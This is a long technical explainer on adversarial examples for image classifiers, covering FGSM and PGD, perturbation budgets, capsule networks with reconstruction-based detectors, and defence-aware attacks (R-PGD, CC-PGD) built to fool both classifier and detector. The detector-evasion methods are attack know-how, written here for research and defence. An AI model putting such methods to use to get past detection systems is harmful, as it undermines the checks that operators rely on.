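# Do adversarial perturbations make images look like the target class, and does this show that a classifier uses human features?

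## What makes a perturbed image adversarial?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a machine-learning model misclassify it, while the correct label stays the same. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and the image-recognition network GoogLeNet labelled the result a gibbon. The pattern changed each pixel value by no more than about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, and a person would still plainly see a panda.

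With most networks, the perturbed image still looks like its original class, but with some it begins to look like the attacker's target class. In *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) reported this for capsule networks, an alternative network design, and took it as a sign that those networks use visual features closer to the ones people use. Whether that inference holds depends partly on what counts as an adversarial example, and the usual definition is weakest when an image starts to resemble another class.

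### Classifiers, perturbations and budgets

An image classifier takes an image x, which is a list of pixel values usually scaled to run from 0 to 1, and returns a score p(c | x) for every class c it knows. The scores add up to one, and the classifier's answer, f(x), is the class with the highest score. Five public image collections supply most of the test cases in this literature:

- MNIST holds handwritten digits in greyscale, 28×28 pixels each.
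- Fashion-MNIST has the same format, with ten kinds of clothing and accessories in place of digits.
- SVHN holds small colour crops of house numbers from street photographs.
- CIFAR-10 holds 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes: airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks.
- ImageNet, in its usual form, holds larger photographs in 1,000 classes, some as narrow as "Chesapeake Bay retriever".

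The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the image x and submits x' = x + δ to the classifier f. If y is the correct class of the original image (the source class), an untargeted attack succeeds when f(x') is any class other than y. A targeted attack succeeds only when f(x') is t, a particular wrong class called the target class. Targeted attacks matter most here because the attacker chooses in advance the class that the image might come to resemble.

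δ must be limited, or the attacker could paste in a photograph of a truck. The limit is called the perturbation budget, ε, and researchers usually state it in one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets each pixel value change by at most 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes this budget as the most common one for CIFAR-10.

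### Finding the perturbation

To find which way to change each pixel, the attacker uses a loss L(x, c), usually −log p(c | x), which is large when the network's score for class c on image x is low. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value increased slightly.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient and moves every value by the whole budget. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) gives the targeted form:

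x' = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, t))

For example, an attacker might want a classifier to label a CIFAR-10 photograph of a horse as "truck", with a budget of 8/255. If one pixel value is 100 on the 0–255 scale and its gradient entry is positive, raising it would raise the loss for "truck", so the attacker lowers it to 92. If a neighbouring value is also 100 but has a negative entry, the attacker raises it to 108. The attacker changes every other value in the same step, and the whole attack takes one gradient computation. An untargeted attack replaces t with y and the minus with a plus, which increases the loss for the correct label.

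Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of the pixel values, to explain how such small shifts can have a large effect. If each of n values moves by ε in whichever direction increases the sum, and the weights have average size m, the sum increases by εmn. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so with ε = 8/255 the sum increases by about 96m, even though each value moves by only about 3% of its range. They argue that real networks behave linearly enough for small shifts to add up in the same way.

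Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the central attack of their work. Turned towards a chosen target, with α for the step size and xₖ for the image after k steps, their update reads:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ − α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₖ, t)) )

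The symbol Π stands for the projection, which moves any value outside the allowed budget back to the nearest permitted one. Values must also stay within the valid pixel range. With steps of 2/255, the horse's pixel might go from 100 to 98, 96, 94 and 92. A fifth step in the same direction would give 90, and the projection would return it to 92. But the other pixels have also changed by then, so the sign of the gradient may have flipped, in which case the value goes back up to 94. FGSM cannot make such corrections. Mądry and colleagues also restarted untargeted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs on a given image ended at very similar losses, but the perturbations they found were far apart. This means many different perturbations within the same budget can fool the same network on the same image.

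Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute its gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks the parameters. In Qin and colleagues' version, for instance, the attacker trains a substitute model with the same architecture, attacks it, and uses the resulting images on the original model. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines a defence-aware attack, which the literature mostly calls "adaptive", as one designed after the defence is fully specified and with knowledge of how it works. Withstanding any weaker attack is weak evidence that a defence works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose own evaluations had attempted adaptive attacks. With capsule networks,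 the defence includes a detector, so a defence-aware attacker has to evade the detector as well as fool the classifier.

Adversarial training turns the attack into a training method. Mądry and colleagues state its objective as a minimum over a maximum, where θ stands for the network's parameters and E for the average over labelled images:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

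The inner part is an attack that looks for the allowed perturbation of each training image that most increases the current network's loss. The outer part adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on those perturbed images. In practice, PGD approximates the inner part. Researchers usually measure the result by robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can try every perturbation, so published figures are upper bounds that a better attack could lower. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Mądry and colleagues reached 46% against their strongest attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports about 74% against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

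Inside the maximum, the objective gives the perturbed image x + δ the same label y as the original image. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged this when they described adversarial training as replacing a human labeller with a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points".

### Has the right answer changed?

Copying the original image's label to the perturbed image is safe only if the perturbation has not changed the true class. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, formalise this with a labelling oracle O, in practice a group of people, which returns the true class of any image or a "garbage" verdict if the image shows no class. In the broadest sense, an adversarial example is then any deliberately made input for which the network's answer differs from the oracle's, f(x') ≠ O(x'). Consulting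 people about every perturbed image is slow and expensive, so researchers instead check that the network's answer has changed and that δ is within the budget. This substitute is sound if every perturbation within the budget preserves the oracle's label. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, state explicitly that the standard definition relies on this assumption.

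*Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, by Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, tests whether adversarial images can mislead people, so it needs a more careful definition than most papers. If "adversarial" meant "differs from human judgement" or "imperceptible to humans", then by definition no image could be adversarial for a human. The paper therefore counts an output as an error when it differs from the label that people gave the clean image, and it does not require the perturbation to be invisible. The perturbation used was visible, at 32 steps on the 0–255 scale, but small enough that a person with unlimited time would still name the original class.

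To see why that last condition matters, suppose that PGD has changed the horse image so that the network classifies it as a truck, and that people with unlimited viewing time also call it a truck. Then O(x') = f(x') = t, and the network is correct. Comparing its output with the clean image's label would still record an error, because that comparison assumes the perturbation has not changed the correct label. Qin and colleagues accordingly write that images which resemble the target class "cease to be 'adversarial'", and later work on capsule networks calls such an attack deflected. If people see neither a horse nor a truck, the old label no longer fits, but "truck" is also wrong.

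### What a budget allows

How likely is it that a small budget changes the right answer? Some arithmetic helps. A 32×32 colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If every one of them moves by the full ε, the ℓ2 length of the perturbation is ε × √3,072, or about 55.4ε. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 therefore allows an ℓ2 change of up to about 1.74, a budget of 16/255 up to about 3.48, and one of 25/255 up to about 5.43. These totals fix how much change there is and leave open where it goes. Consider a patch of 25 grey pixels, all at 128, and a budget of 25 steps:

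```
scattered                  stroke

103 153 103 103 103        103 103 153 103 103
103 103 103 103 153        103 103 153 103 103
103 103 153 103 103        103 103 153 103 103
153 103 103 103 103        103 103 153 103 103
103 103 103 153 103        103 103 153 103 103
```

Both patches contain five pixels at 153 and twenty at 103. Every pixel has changed by 25 steps, so both changes have the same ℓ∞ norm and the same ℓ2 norm (125 steps, or 0.49 on the 0–1 scale). The left-hand patch is speckle, and the right-hand one has a light vertical bar, 50 steps brighter than its surroundings, that in the right place could pass for the upright of a digit or the leg of an animal. Every ℓp norm is the same for both changes because it depends only on how much each pixel changed.

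The same thing happens with real images in MNIST. Goodfellow and colleagues remark that people easily read digits covered by perturbations of up to 0.25. Tramèr and colleagues allowed slightly larger perturbations, up to 0.3, and moved each of 100 test digits towards the nearest digit of another class, without consulting any network. They then asked people what they saw, and counted an attempt as successful if more than 70% agreed on a new label. The automated version succeeded for 21% of the digits and a version made by hand for 26%. At 0.4 the figures were 37% and 88%. One network was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of test digits under any perturbation up to 0.4. It agreed with the human labels on 12% of the handmade images, because it kept giving the old label after the digit had become a different one. Qin and colleagues run PGD on MNIST at 0.3, which is already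 enough to change the right answer for some digits.

A perturbation with a large norm does not always make an image look different. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, point to slightly rotated or shifted CIFAR-10 images. These look much the same as the originals but are at an ℓ2 distance of at least 15.83 from them, about nine times the maximum that the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows.

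A perturbation of 8/255 can be large enough to change how people label a colour photograph. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their most robust network got wrong under attack. Three members of the research team and the language model GPT-4 labelled each perturbed image. An image counted as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. 727 images were invalid, and in 39% of those, about 280 images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The study was small and its human judges were not independent. Some of the photographs must also have been hard before any attack, since the network misclassified roughly 630 of the 10,000 clean test images. But people were much less accurate on the attacked versions than on the clean ones, so the attack itself caused many of their errors.

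Attacks do not necessarily draw strokes. The budget permits a coherent change, but the network's gradients determine which change the attacker makes. Goodfellow and colleagues computed the most damaging perturbation exactly for a simple linear model that separates 3s from 7s, and a person would not readily connect that perturbation with either digit.

Three questions about a perturbed image need separate answers: whether the model was fooled, whether the image looks different from the original, and whether it looks like the target class. The model was fooled if its output differs from the label that people with enough time would give the perturbed image. Showing the two images side by side settles whether they look different, but the difference may be only visible speckle. Resemblance to the target class, or target resemblance, comes in degrees, so it can increase without changing the label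 people give. For example, a horse with a faint suggestion of wheels looks more like a truck than it did before, but if people still call it a horse, a network that answers "truck" is wrong.

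## How do reconstructions push attacks on capsule networks towards the target class?

Capsule networks have a decoder that rebuilds the input image from the part of the network's representation that belongs to the predicted class. Qin and colleagues used this decoder to detect attacks. An attacker who only has to fool a classifier follows the gradient of the classification loss alone. To evade the detector as well, the attacker also has to follow the decoder's gradient, which points at least partly towards pictures of the target class.

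### Capsules, routing and the decoder

In an ordinary convolutional neural network (CNN), each unit outputs a single number, roughly how strongly a feature is present. A capsule is a small group of units that outputs a vector. *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) uses the vector's length to represent the probability that an object or part is in the image, and its direction to represent properties such as position, size, slant and stroke thickness. Two handwritten 3s with different slants should therefore give vectors in the "3" capsule that have the same length but point in different directions. Later papers call the numbers in the vector pose parameters.

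A length can only serve as a probability if it stays below one. If s is the total input to a capsule, its output v is

v = ( ‖s‖² / (1 + ‖s‖²) ) · ( s / ‖s‖ )

The output has the same direction as the input, but an input of length 0.1 gives an output of length 0.01, and an input of length 10 gives one of length 0.99.

Their network for MNIST has 1,152 low-level capsules, which respond to small fragments of the image, and ten digit capsules, one per class, which each output a vector of 16 numbers. For each digit, a low-level capsule multiplies its output by a learned matrix to predict the pose the digit would have if the fragment were part of it. Each digit capsule then takes a weighted sum of the predictions it receives, and a procedure called routing by agreement adjusts the weights. A low-level capsule starts with a weight of 0.1 for each of the ten digits. The network takes the scalar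 product of each prediction with the digit capsule's current output, and increases the weight where the two agree. If the scalar product is 2 for the "3" capsule and 0 for the other nine, the weight for "3" rises from 0.1 to about 0.45 and the others fall to about 0.06. After three rounds, a digit capsule tends to have a long vector if many fragments predicted the same pose for it. The network chooses the digit whose capsule has the longest vector.

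Training penalises the network if the vector for the correct class is shorter than 0.9 or the vector for any other class is longer than 0.1. Sabour and colleagues added a second penalty to make the digit capsules record the pose as well as the class. During training they set all the digit vectors except the correct one to zero and fed the result to a decoder, three fully connected layers that output 784 pixel values. The second penalty is the squared difference between those values and the input image, multiplied by 0.0005 so that classification still dominates. Adding it reduced the test error on MNIST from 0.35% to 0.25%. Sabour and colleagues designed the decoder to aid training, without adversarial attacks in mind.

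The resulting reconstruction is class-conditional because the decoder has to rebuild the whole picture from only the 16 numbers in one class's capsule. When Sabour and colleagues changed one of those numbers slightly and ran the decoder again, the digit's width, slant or stroke thickness changed. They also showed a test image of a 5 that the network had classified as a 3. The decoder produced a 3 from the "3" capsule and a 5 from the "5" capsule.

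### From training aid to detector

In *DARCCC* (Detecting Adversaries by Reconstruction from Class Conditional Capsules), Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018) used the decoder to detect adversarial images. At test time the correct class is unknown, so the decoder receives the capsule of the predicted class. On a clean image, the prediction is usually right and the reconstruction is close to the input. After a successful attack, the network predicts the target class, so the decoder receives that class's capsule instead of the correct one. Frosst and colleagues used FGSM to make the network classify a 6 and a 9 as 1s, and the reconstructions looked more like 1s than the attacked images did.

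The detector measures this mismatch. If f(x) is the predicted class, v_f(x) that class's pose vector and r the decoder, the reconstruction distance is

d(x) = ‖ r(v_f(x)) − x ‖₂

and the detector flags the image as adversarial if d(x) is greater than a threshold θ. To set θ, Frosst and colleagues measured d on clean validation images and took the 95th percentile. With 1,000 validation images, 950 would have a distance at or below θ. The detector therefore raises a false alarm on about 5% of clean images, and nobody has to show it any attacks beforehand.

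Is the capsule design necessary for this, or would any network with a decoder do? For comparison, Frosst and colleagues built two convolutional networks with the same number of parameters as the capsule network. Qin and colleagues kept both and called them CNN+CR and CNN+R:

- CNN+CR divides its last hidden layer into one group of units per class. The sum of a group is the score for its class, and the decoder receives only the predicted class's group.
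- CNN+R has the same kind of decoder, but it receives the whole last hidden layer, whatever the predicted class.

Comparing CNN+CR with CNN+R shows the effect of conditioning the reconstruction on a class. Comparing the capsule network (CapsNet) with CNN+CR shows what the capsules add.

Qin and colleagues posted the first version of their paper in July 2019, with more attacks and a new way to score the detector. A revised version appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2020 and added CIFAR-10. All three networks had similar error rates on clean images: 0.6–0.7% on MNIST, 9.3–9.6% on Fashion-MNIST and 9.3–10.7% on SVHN.

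Their score, the undetected rate, is the share of all attempted attacks that both fool the classifier and pass the detector. An attack that doesn't fool the classifier does no harm, so it doesn't count as undetected even if it passes the detector. If 500 of 1,000 attempts fool the classifier and 100 of those also pass the detector, the success rate is 50% and the undetected rate is 10%, written 50/10 below.

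The detection method worked almost perfectly against ordinary attacks on MNIST. Targeted PGD fooled CapsNet in 86% of attempts, CNN+CR in 95% and CNN+R in 100%, and none of the three detectors missed a successful attack. The method also caught some errors on images that had not been attacked. CapsNet misclassified 92% of a set of MNIST digits with altered contrast, and its detector flagged every error. CNN+R's detector missed errors on 49% of all the images in that set.

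The defence was much weaker on SVHN. Against CapsNet, targeted PGD scored 84/46, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a successful perturbation with a small ℓ2 norm, scored 100/90. Qin and colleagues attribute the weakness to the ℓ2 distance, which measures visual similarity less well for colour photographs than for simple greyscale images.

### Attacking the classifier and the detector together

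PGD is not designed to evade the detector, so the zeros on MNIST are weak evidence of security. Frosst and colleagues had already tried a defence-aware attack in 2018. They modified the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats small FGSM steps much as PGD does, so that it also reduced the reconstruction distance. Qin and colleagues did the same with PGD and called the result the Reconstructive Attack, or R-PGD.

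Each round of R-PGD updates the perturbation δ twice. For a chosen target class t, the classification update is

δ ← clip( δ − c · β · sign(∇ L(x + δ, t)) )

and the reconstruction update that follows it is

δ ← clip( δ − c · (1 − β) · sign(∇ ‖ r(v_t) − (x + δ) ‖₂) )

Both gradients are with respect to δ. The classification update is an ordinary targeted PGD step. The reconstruction update reduces the distance between the perturbed image and the image the decoder produces from the target class's capsule. "Clip" keeps δ within the budget after each update, c is the step size, and β, between 0 and 1, divides the step between the two updates.

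Qin and colleagues set c to 0.01, which is about 2.55 steps on the 0–255 scale. If β is 0.7, the classification update moves each pixel value by about 1.8 steps and the reconstruction update moves it by about 0.8. When both updates brighten a pixel, its value rises by about 2.55 steps in that round. When they have opposite signs, the pixel still moves about 1 step in the direction that helps classification. Each update uses only the sign of its gradient, so when the signs differ, the update with the larger weight determines which way the pixel moves, however small its gradient is there, and when β is below 0.5 that is the reconstruction update.

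Qin and colleagues tuned β separately for each network and dataset to make the attack as strong as possible, and ran 1,000 rounds on MNIST, 500 on Fashion-MNIST and 200 on SVHN. They also tried following the gradient of the sum of the two losses, but alternating between the updates gave a stronger attack.

### Why the reconstruction update can add features of the target

Write x' for the perturbed image, r for its reconstruction from the target capsule, and e = x' − r for the difference between them. Changing x' affects the length of e in two ways: it changes the image itself, and it changes the pose vector in the target capsule, which in turn changes r. If J is the matrix of derivatives of r with respect to x', the gradient of the distance is

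∇‖e‖ = (e − Jᵀe) / ‖e‖

The attacker moves the image against this gradient. The term e moves each pixel towards its value in the reconstruction. For example, if a pixel is 100 in the image and 180 in the reconstruction, this term raises it. The term Jᵀe changes the image so that the decoder's output gets closer to the image.

An attacker might want the network to classify an image of a 3 as a 0. The decoder may produce a ring from the "0" capsule. Adjusting the pose can make the ring narrower or more slanted, so that it covers as much of the 3 as possible. Where the ring and the 3 still differ, the attack moves the pixels towards their values in the ring, which fades the middle stroke of the 3 and begins to fill the gap on its left. The budget limits how much each pixel can change. At 25/255, a pixel that starts at 100 cannot rise above 125, even if its value in the ring is 180.

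The capsule network's narrow representation strengthens the pull. In Sabour and colleagues' MNIST network, the reconstruction depends on the image only through the 16 numbers in one capsule, so the pose adjustment can act in at most 16 of the 784 dimensions of pixel space. In the remaining 768 or more, the reconstruction update only pulls the image towards the decoder's output. In CNN+R, by contrast, the decoder receives the whole layer and can reproduce the original 3 even when the network's answer is 0. If a decoder copied its input perfectly, e would be zero and the reconstruction update would not change the image.

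This pull can produce a recognisable 0 only if the decoder's output looks like a 0, which isn't guaranteed. Sabour and colleagues trained the decoder only on the pose vectors of correct classes in real images. An attack can push a capsule to values that never occurred in training, where the output may be meaningless. Frosst and colleagues found that, for some images attacked with FGSM, none of the ten capsules gave a sensible reconstruction. R-PGD discourages such outputs because a meaningless reconstruction is usually far from the image. But the attacker only needs to bring the distance below θ, which may happen well before the image looks like the target.

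Frosst put the point more strongly in a talk that Ca (2019) covered for the AI news site Synced, saying that the approach essentially forces the attacker to produce "some new thing that is the target class". He was speaking about the successor to the Qin network that *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes. Its training adds a cycle-consistency loss, which feeds the winning capsule's reconstruction back into the classifier and penalises the network if the classifier does not assign it to the same class as the input. This loss addresses the weak point in the argument by encouraging reconstructions that look like their class, at least to the network's own classifier.

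### How well the attack worked

The table gives success rate / undetected rate, in per cent, for targeted white-box attacks. Qin and colleagues chose the target classes at random. The budgets are ℓ∞ limits on the 0–1 scale.

| Dataset and budget | Network | PGD | R-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | CapsNet | 86 / 0 | 50.7 / 33.7 |
| | CNN+CR | 95 / 0 | 98.6 / 68.1 |
| | CNN+R | 100 / 0 | 95.5 / 71.2 |
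| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | CapsNet | 55 / 10 | 53.7 / 29.8 |
| | CNN+CR | 89 / 28 | 78.1 / 72.0 |
| | CNN+R | 98 / 19 | 94.6 / 88.4 |
| SVHN, 0.1 | CapsNet | 84 / 46 | 82.0 / 79.2 |
| | CNN+CR | 99 / 90 | 99.0 / 97.9 |
| | CNN+R | 100 / 86 | 99.5 / 99.3 |

For CNN+CR on Fashion-MNIST, the paper gives 78.1/72.0 in its appendix and 89.8/84.4 in its main text. The main-text numbers match the appendix's result for an untargeted version of a different attack, so they are probably a copying error. CapsNet has the lowest rates whichever pair is correct.

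Qin and colleagues write that R-PGD is "significantly less successful" than the standard attack at changing the prediction. This holds for CapsNet on MNIST, where the attack's success rate fell from 86% to 50.7%. Against CapsNet on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, the rate fell by only one or two points, and against CNN+CR on MNIST it rose slightly. So having to satisfy the decoder made it much harder to fool the classifier in one of the three capsule experiments and slightly harder in the other two.

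Dividing the undetected rate by the success rate gives the share of successful attacks that got past each detector. On MNIST this share was 66% for CapsNet, 69% for CNN+CR and 75% for CNN+R. CapsNet's detector did little better than the others, so its advantage on MNIST came mostly from the network being harder to fool. On Fashion-MNIST its detector made a large difference, letting through 55% of successful attacks, compared with 92% for CNN+CR. On SVHN, CapsNet's detector let through 97% and was close to useless against an attacker who knew about it.

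CapsNet looked much stronger against black-box attacks. With targeted R-PGD on MNIST, the undetected rate was 1.0% for CapsNet, 11.0% for CNN+CR and 4.8% for CNN+R. *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks* (2021) describes a later attack that targets the low-level capsules' predictions instead of the final outputs. This attack also bypassed the detector on Fashion-MNIST.

The undetected rate on SVHN was 79.2%, but Qin and colleagues argue that this is partly a success for the defence. Many of the attacked images had come to look like the target class, and they say a detector that lets such an image through is "arguably behaving correctly".

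### The pictures of house numbers

Frosst and colleagues published the first such pictures in 2018. They took ten random SVHN images and attacked each network with 100 steps of their reconstructive BIM, with 0 as the target. They wrote that several of the results looked like 0s and so were not really adversarial. They took this to imply that the attack's gradient is aligned with the "true data manifold", the set of images that look like real data. On Fashion-MNIST, with trousers as the target, only the attacks on the capsule network produced images that resembled trousers, and even those attacks did not turn any shoes into trousers.

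However, the 2018 pictures may have been made with almost no limit on how much each pixel could change. In their tests of standard BIM, Frosst and colleagues set this limit, ε, to the step size times the number of steps. If they applied the same rule here, 100 steps of 0.01 gave an ε of 1, which allows any pixel to take any value. An attack with that limit can turn any image into a 0, so the interesting result is that the gradients led to one.

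Qin and colleagues repeated the demonstration at 25/255, or about 0.098, nearly the same budget as in their SVHN results. They present a grid with source photographs in the top row and attacks with target class 0 in the rows below, using R-PGD on CapsNet, CNN+CR and CNN+R, and plain PGD on CNN+R. They drew the examples at random from attacks that had both fooled the classifier and passed the detector. They judged by eye that many of the CapsNet images resemble 0s and that this rarely happens with the convolutional networks. Another grid in the appendix shows R-PGD attacks on CapsNet for randomly chosen inputs, including failed attempts, and they again say that many of the images resemble their targets.

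Random sampling prevents researchers from showing only the most convincing images, but the evidence is still limited. Nobody outside the research team rated the images, and Qin and colleagues give no count more specific than "many". The main grid covers one dataset and one target class, and readers who know that the target is 0 may find it easier to see a 0 in the images. In the 2019 version, Qin and colleagues acknowledged that some R-PGD images do not resemble the target and are "typically adversarial".

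The grid also lacks a row for plain PGD on CapsNet, so a reader cannot tell how much of the resemblance comes from the network and how much from the reconstruction update, which pulls the image towards the decoder's version of a 0. The 2019 text does attribute the resemblance to attacks that take the reconstruction error into account, and says that standard attacks do not produce it. The corresponding passage of the ICLR version contrasts attacks on CNNs with attacks on CapsNets, which makes the role of the attack less clear.

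If the 2019 remark is right, it also limits Frosst's claim that attackers are forced to make images resemble the target class, because plain PGD passed the SVHN detector in 46% of attempts on CapsNet without producing that resemblance. The reconstruction update may well move an image towards a 0, but an attacker on SVHN could often evade detection without making the image look like one.

### From the pictures to human features

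The ICLR version also draws a stronger conclusion than the 2019 version. In 2019, Qin and colleagues wrote that the capsule model "may be relying on human-detectable visually coherent features". In the ICLR version, they concluded from their visual comparisons that it "relies on visual features similar to those used by humans". The SVHN grid is the same kind of evidence in both versions. As further evidence, they cite R-PGD's higher success rate on CapsNet when the source and target classes look alike.

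The decoder alone doesn't easily explain the results for CNN+CR. The CNN+CR decoder also receives only the predicted class's units, so R-PGD should push its images towards the target class too, yet Qin and colleagues report that the images rarely resemble that class. Either the capsules themselves contribute, which is how Qin and colleagues interpret the difference, or the CNN+CR decoder can reproduce a source image from the wrong class's units well enough to weaken the push. The second explanation is possible because a CNN+CR group's score is just the sum of its units, so many different patterns of unit values give the same score and could carry details of the source.

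The method may stop working on larger and more varied photographs. Frosst and colleagues warned in 2018 that two CIFAR-10 or ImageNet pictures can have similar content and still be far apart in ℓ2 distance, in which case d(x) no longer measures whether the reconstruction shows the right thing. The ICLR version of the Qin paper extended the detector to CIFAR-10, with a deeper decoder and a budget of 8/255. CapsNet reached 92.2% accuracy on clean images, and its detector outperformed that of a variant whose decoder received all the capsules, which supports conditioning on the class. But Qin and colleagues published only detection curves for CIFAR-10, without any attacked images, so readers can't check whether those images look like the target class.

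Backgrounds are a further problem, because the decoder has to rebuild the entire image from the vector of one class. This is reasonable for a digit on a black background, but in an ImageNet photograph of a dog in a kitchen, the "dog" capsule would also have to encode the kitchen, which Qin and colleagues concede "seems misguided". Sabour and colleagues met a related problem in 2017. Their capsules did better when they could account for everything in the image, and the researchers partly blamed the varied backgrounds of CIFAR-10 for an error rate of 10.6%, even with seven networks combined.

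## Do people see the target class in images that fool capsule networks?

Yao Qin, Nicholas Frosst, Colin Raffel, Garrison Cottrell and Geoffrey Hinton, who had all worked on the capsule detector, built a new capsule network in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks* and asked people to label images that had fooled it. In the set with the clearest result, people labeled 69.7% of the attacked house numbers as the attacker's target digit, compared with 14.3% for images made to attack an ordinary CNN. However, the two sets of images came from different attacks, and only the capsule network's images had to get past a detector.

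### Defending, detecting and deflecting

Suppose an attacker perturbs a photograph of a 0 to make a network classify it as an 8. If the image still looks like a 0 and the network still classifies it as a 0, the defense has worked. If it looks like a 0 but the network classifies it as an 8, a detector may flag the mismatch. If it now looks like an 8 and the network classifies it as an 8, the attack has been deflected.

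A deflected attack can still cause an error. If someone alters a photograph of a house number so that the 0 looks like an 8, the house still has a 0 on its door, and a system that records an 8 is wrong. But a person checking the altered photograph would make the same mistake, so the error is no longer specific to the network.

The team's SVHN attacks could change each pixel value by at most 16 steps out of 255. Some of the deflected images looked so different from their originals that the researchers compared the pixel values and confirmed that the attack had stayed within this limit. In a dim photograph where the digit is only 30 steps brighter than the wall, coordinated changes of 16 steps can erase a stroke or draw a new one. In the doctoral dissertation *Detecting, Diagnosing, Deflecting and Designing Adversarial Attacks*, Qin concludes that limiting the norm of a perturbation does not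 guarantee that an image keeps its class.

### A network that checks its own reconstructions

The earlier decoder had to rebuild the background from one class's capsule, so the new network adds separate background capsules. It has 25 output capsules, ten for the classes and 15 for the background. The decoder receives the predicted class's capsule and all the background capsules. On SVHN each capsule holds four numbers, so only four of the decoder's 64 input numbers come from the predicted digit's capsule.

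This arrangement has a risk. The background capsules could also carry details of the original digit, and the decoder could then redraw that digit whichever class the network predicted. The cycle-consistency loss works against this:

ℓ_cyc = ℓ( f(r(v_f(x))), f(x) )

The symbols f, v and r mean the same as in the earlier detector, and the outer ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, −log p. Suppose the network classifies a photograph as a 4. The loss is about 0.11 if the classifier then gives the reconstruction a score of 0.9 for "4", and about 1.61 if the score is 0.2. The team multiplied this loss by 0.0005 and added it to the usual classification and reconstruction losses. The finished network correctly classified 96.5% of clean SVHN images and 92.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images.

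Only the network's own classifier is used to check the picture here, so a decoder could in principle satisfy the loss with a pattern that the classifier labels a 4 but people don't see as one. The reconstruction loss discourages this during training by also requiring the picture to match a real photograph of a 4, but neither loss covers the unfamiliar capsule values that an attack can produce.

### Three detectors

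The defence runs three detectors and flags an image if any one of them objects:

- The global threshold detector is the earlier method, with its fixed threshold on the reconstruction distance.
- The local best detector rebuilds the image from every class's capsule in turn, and flags it if the predicted class's reconstruction is not the closest.
- The cycle-consistency detector feeds the predicted class's reconstruction back into the classifier, and flags the image if the classifier gives the reconstruction a different class.

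In one published example, PGD makes the network classify a picture of a 4 as a 3. The "3" capsule's reconstruction is at a distance of 10 from the attacked image, and the "4" capsule's is at 9. A global threshold of 12 would not flag this image. The local best detector flags it because the "4" capsule's reconstruction is closer, though only by one unit. The cycle-consistency detector also flags it, because the classifier labels the "3" capsule's reconstruction a 4.

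The cycle-consistency detector depends on the new training loss. When the team trained the same network without that loss, the detector flagged 33.46% of clean CIFAR-10 images, far too many for practical use. With the loss, it was the most effective of the three detectors against standard attacks at low false-alarm rates. The full defence let through fewer than 10% of white-box PGD attacks on SVHN and about 22% on CIFAR-10.

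### An attack on all three detectors

To test the defence against an attacker who knows how it works, the team designed CC-PGD, short for cycle-consistent PGD. Like R-PGD, it alternates ordinary PGD steps towards the target class t with a second update. In CC-PGD the second update reduces a combined loss, written here for an image that the network already classifies as t:

ℓ_r = α₁ · ‖ r(v_t) − x' ‖₂ − α₂ · D + α₃ · ℓ( f(r(v_t)), t )

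The α₁ term brings the image closer to the target capsule's reconstruction, to evade the global threshold detector. D is the average distance between the image and the reconstructions from the other nine classes, and increasing it should help evade the local best detector. The α₃ term makes the classifier assign the target capsule's reconstruction to the target class, to evade the cycle-consistency detector.

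The attack worked best when the team set α₂ to 0 and did not directly try to evade the local best detector. They suggest that the α₁ and α₂ terms conflict because all the reconstructions share the background capsules, so a change that brings one reconstruction closer to the image tends to bring the others closer too. They set α₁ to 1 and α₃ to 20, and ran 200 rounds with a step size of 0.01.

The α₃ term, which R-PGD lacked, changes the reconstruction until the network classifies it as the target. An image that passes the detectors is therefore close to a picture that the network assigns to the target class. Only human judgments can show whether that picture also looks like the target to people.

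The table shows the percentage of attacks that made the network predict the target class, before any detector was applied. The perturbation budget was 16/255 on SVHN and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Attacker's access | PGD | CC-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | White-box | 96.0 | 69.0 |
| SVHN | Black-box | 28.7 | 37.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | White-box | 49.3 | 46.8 |
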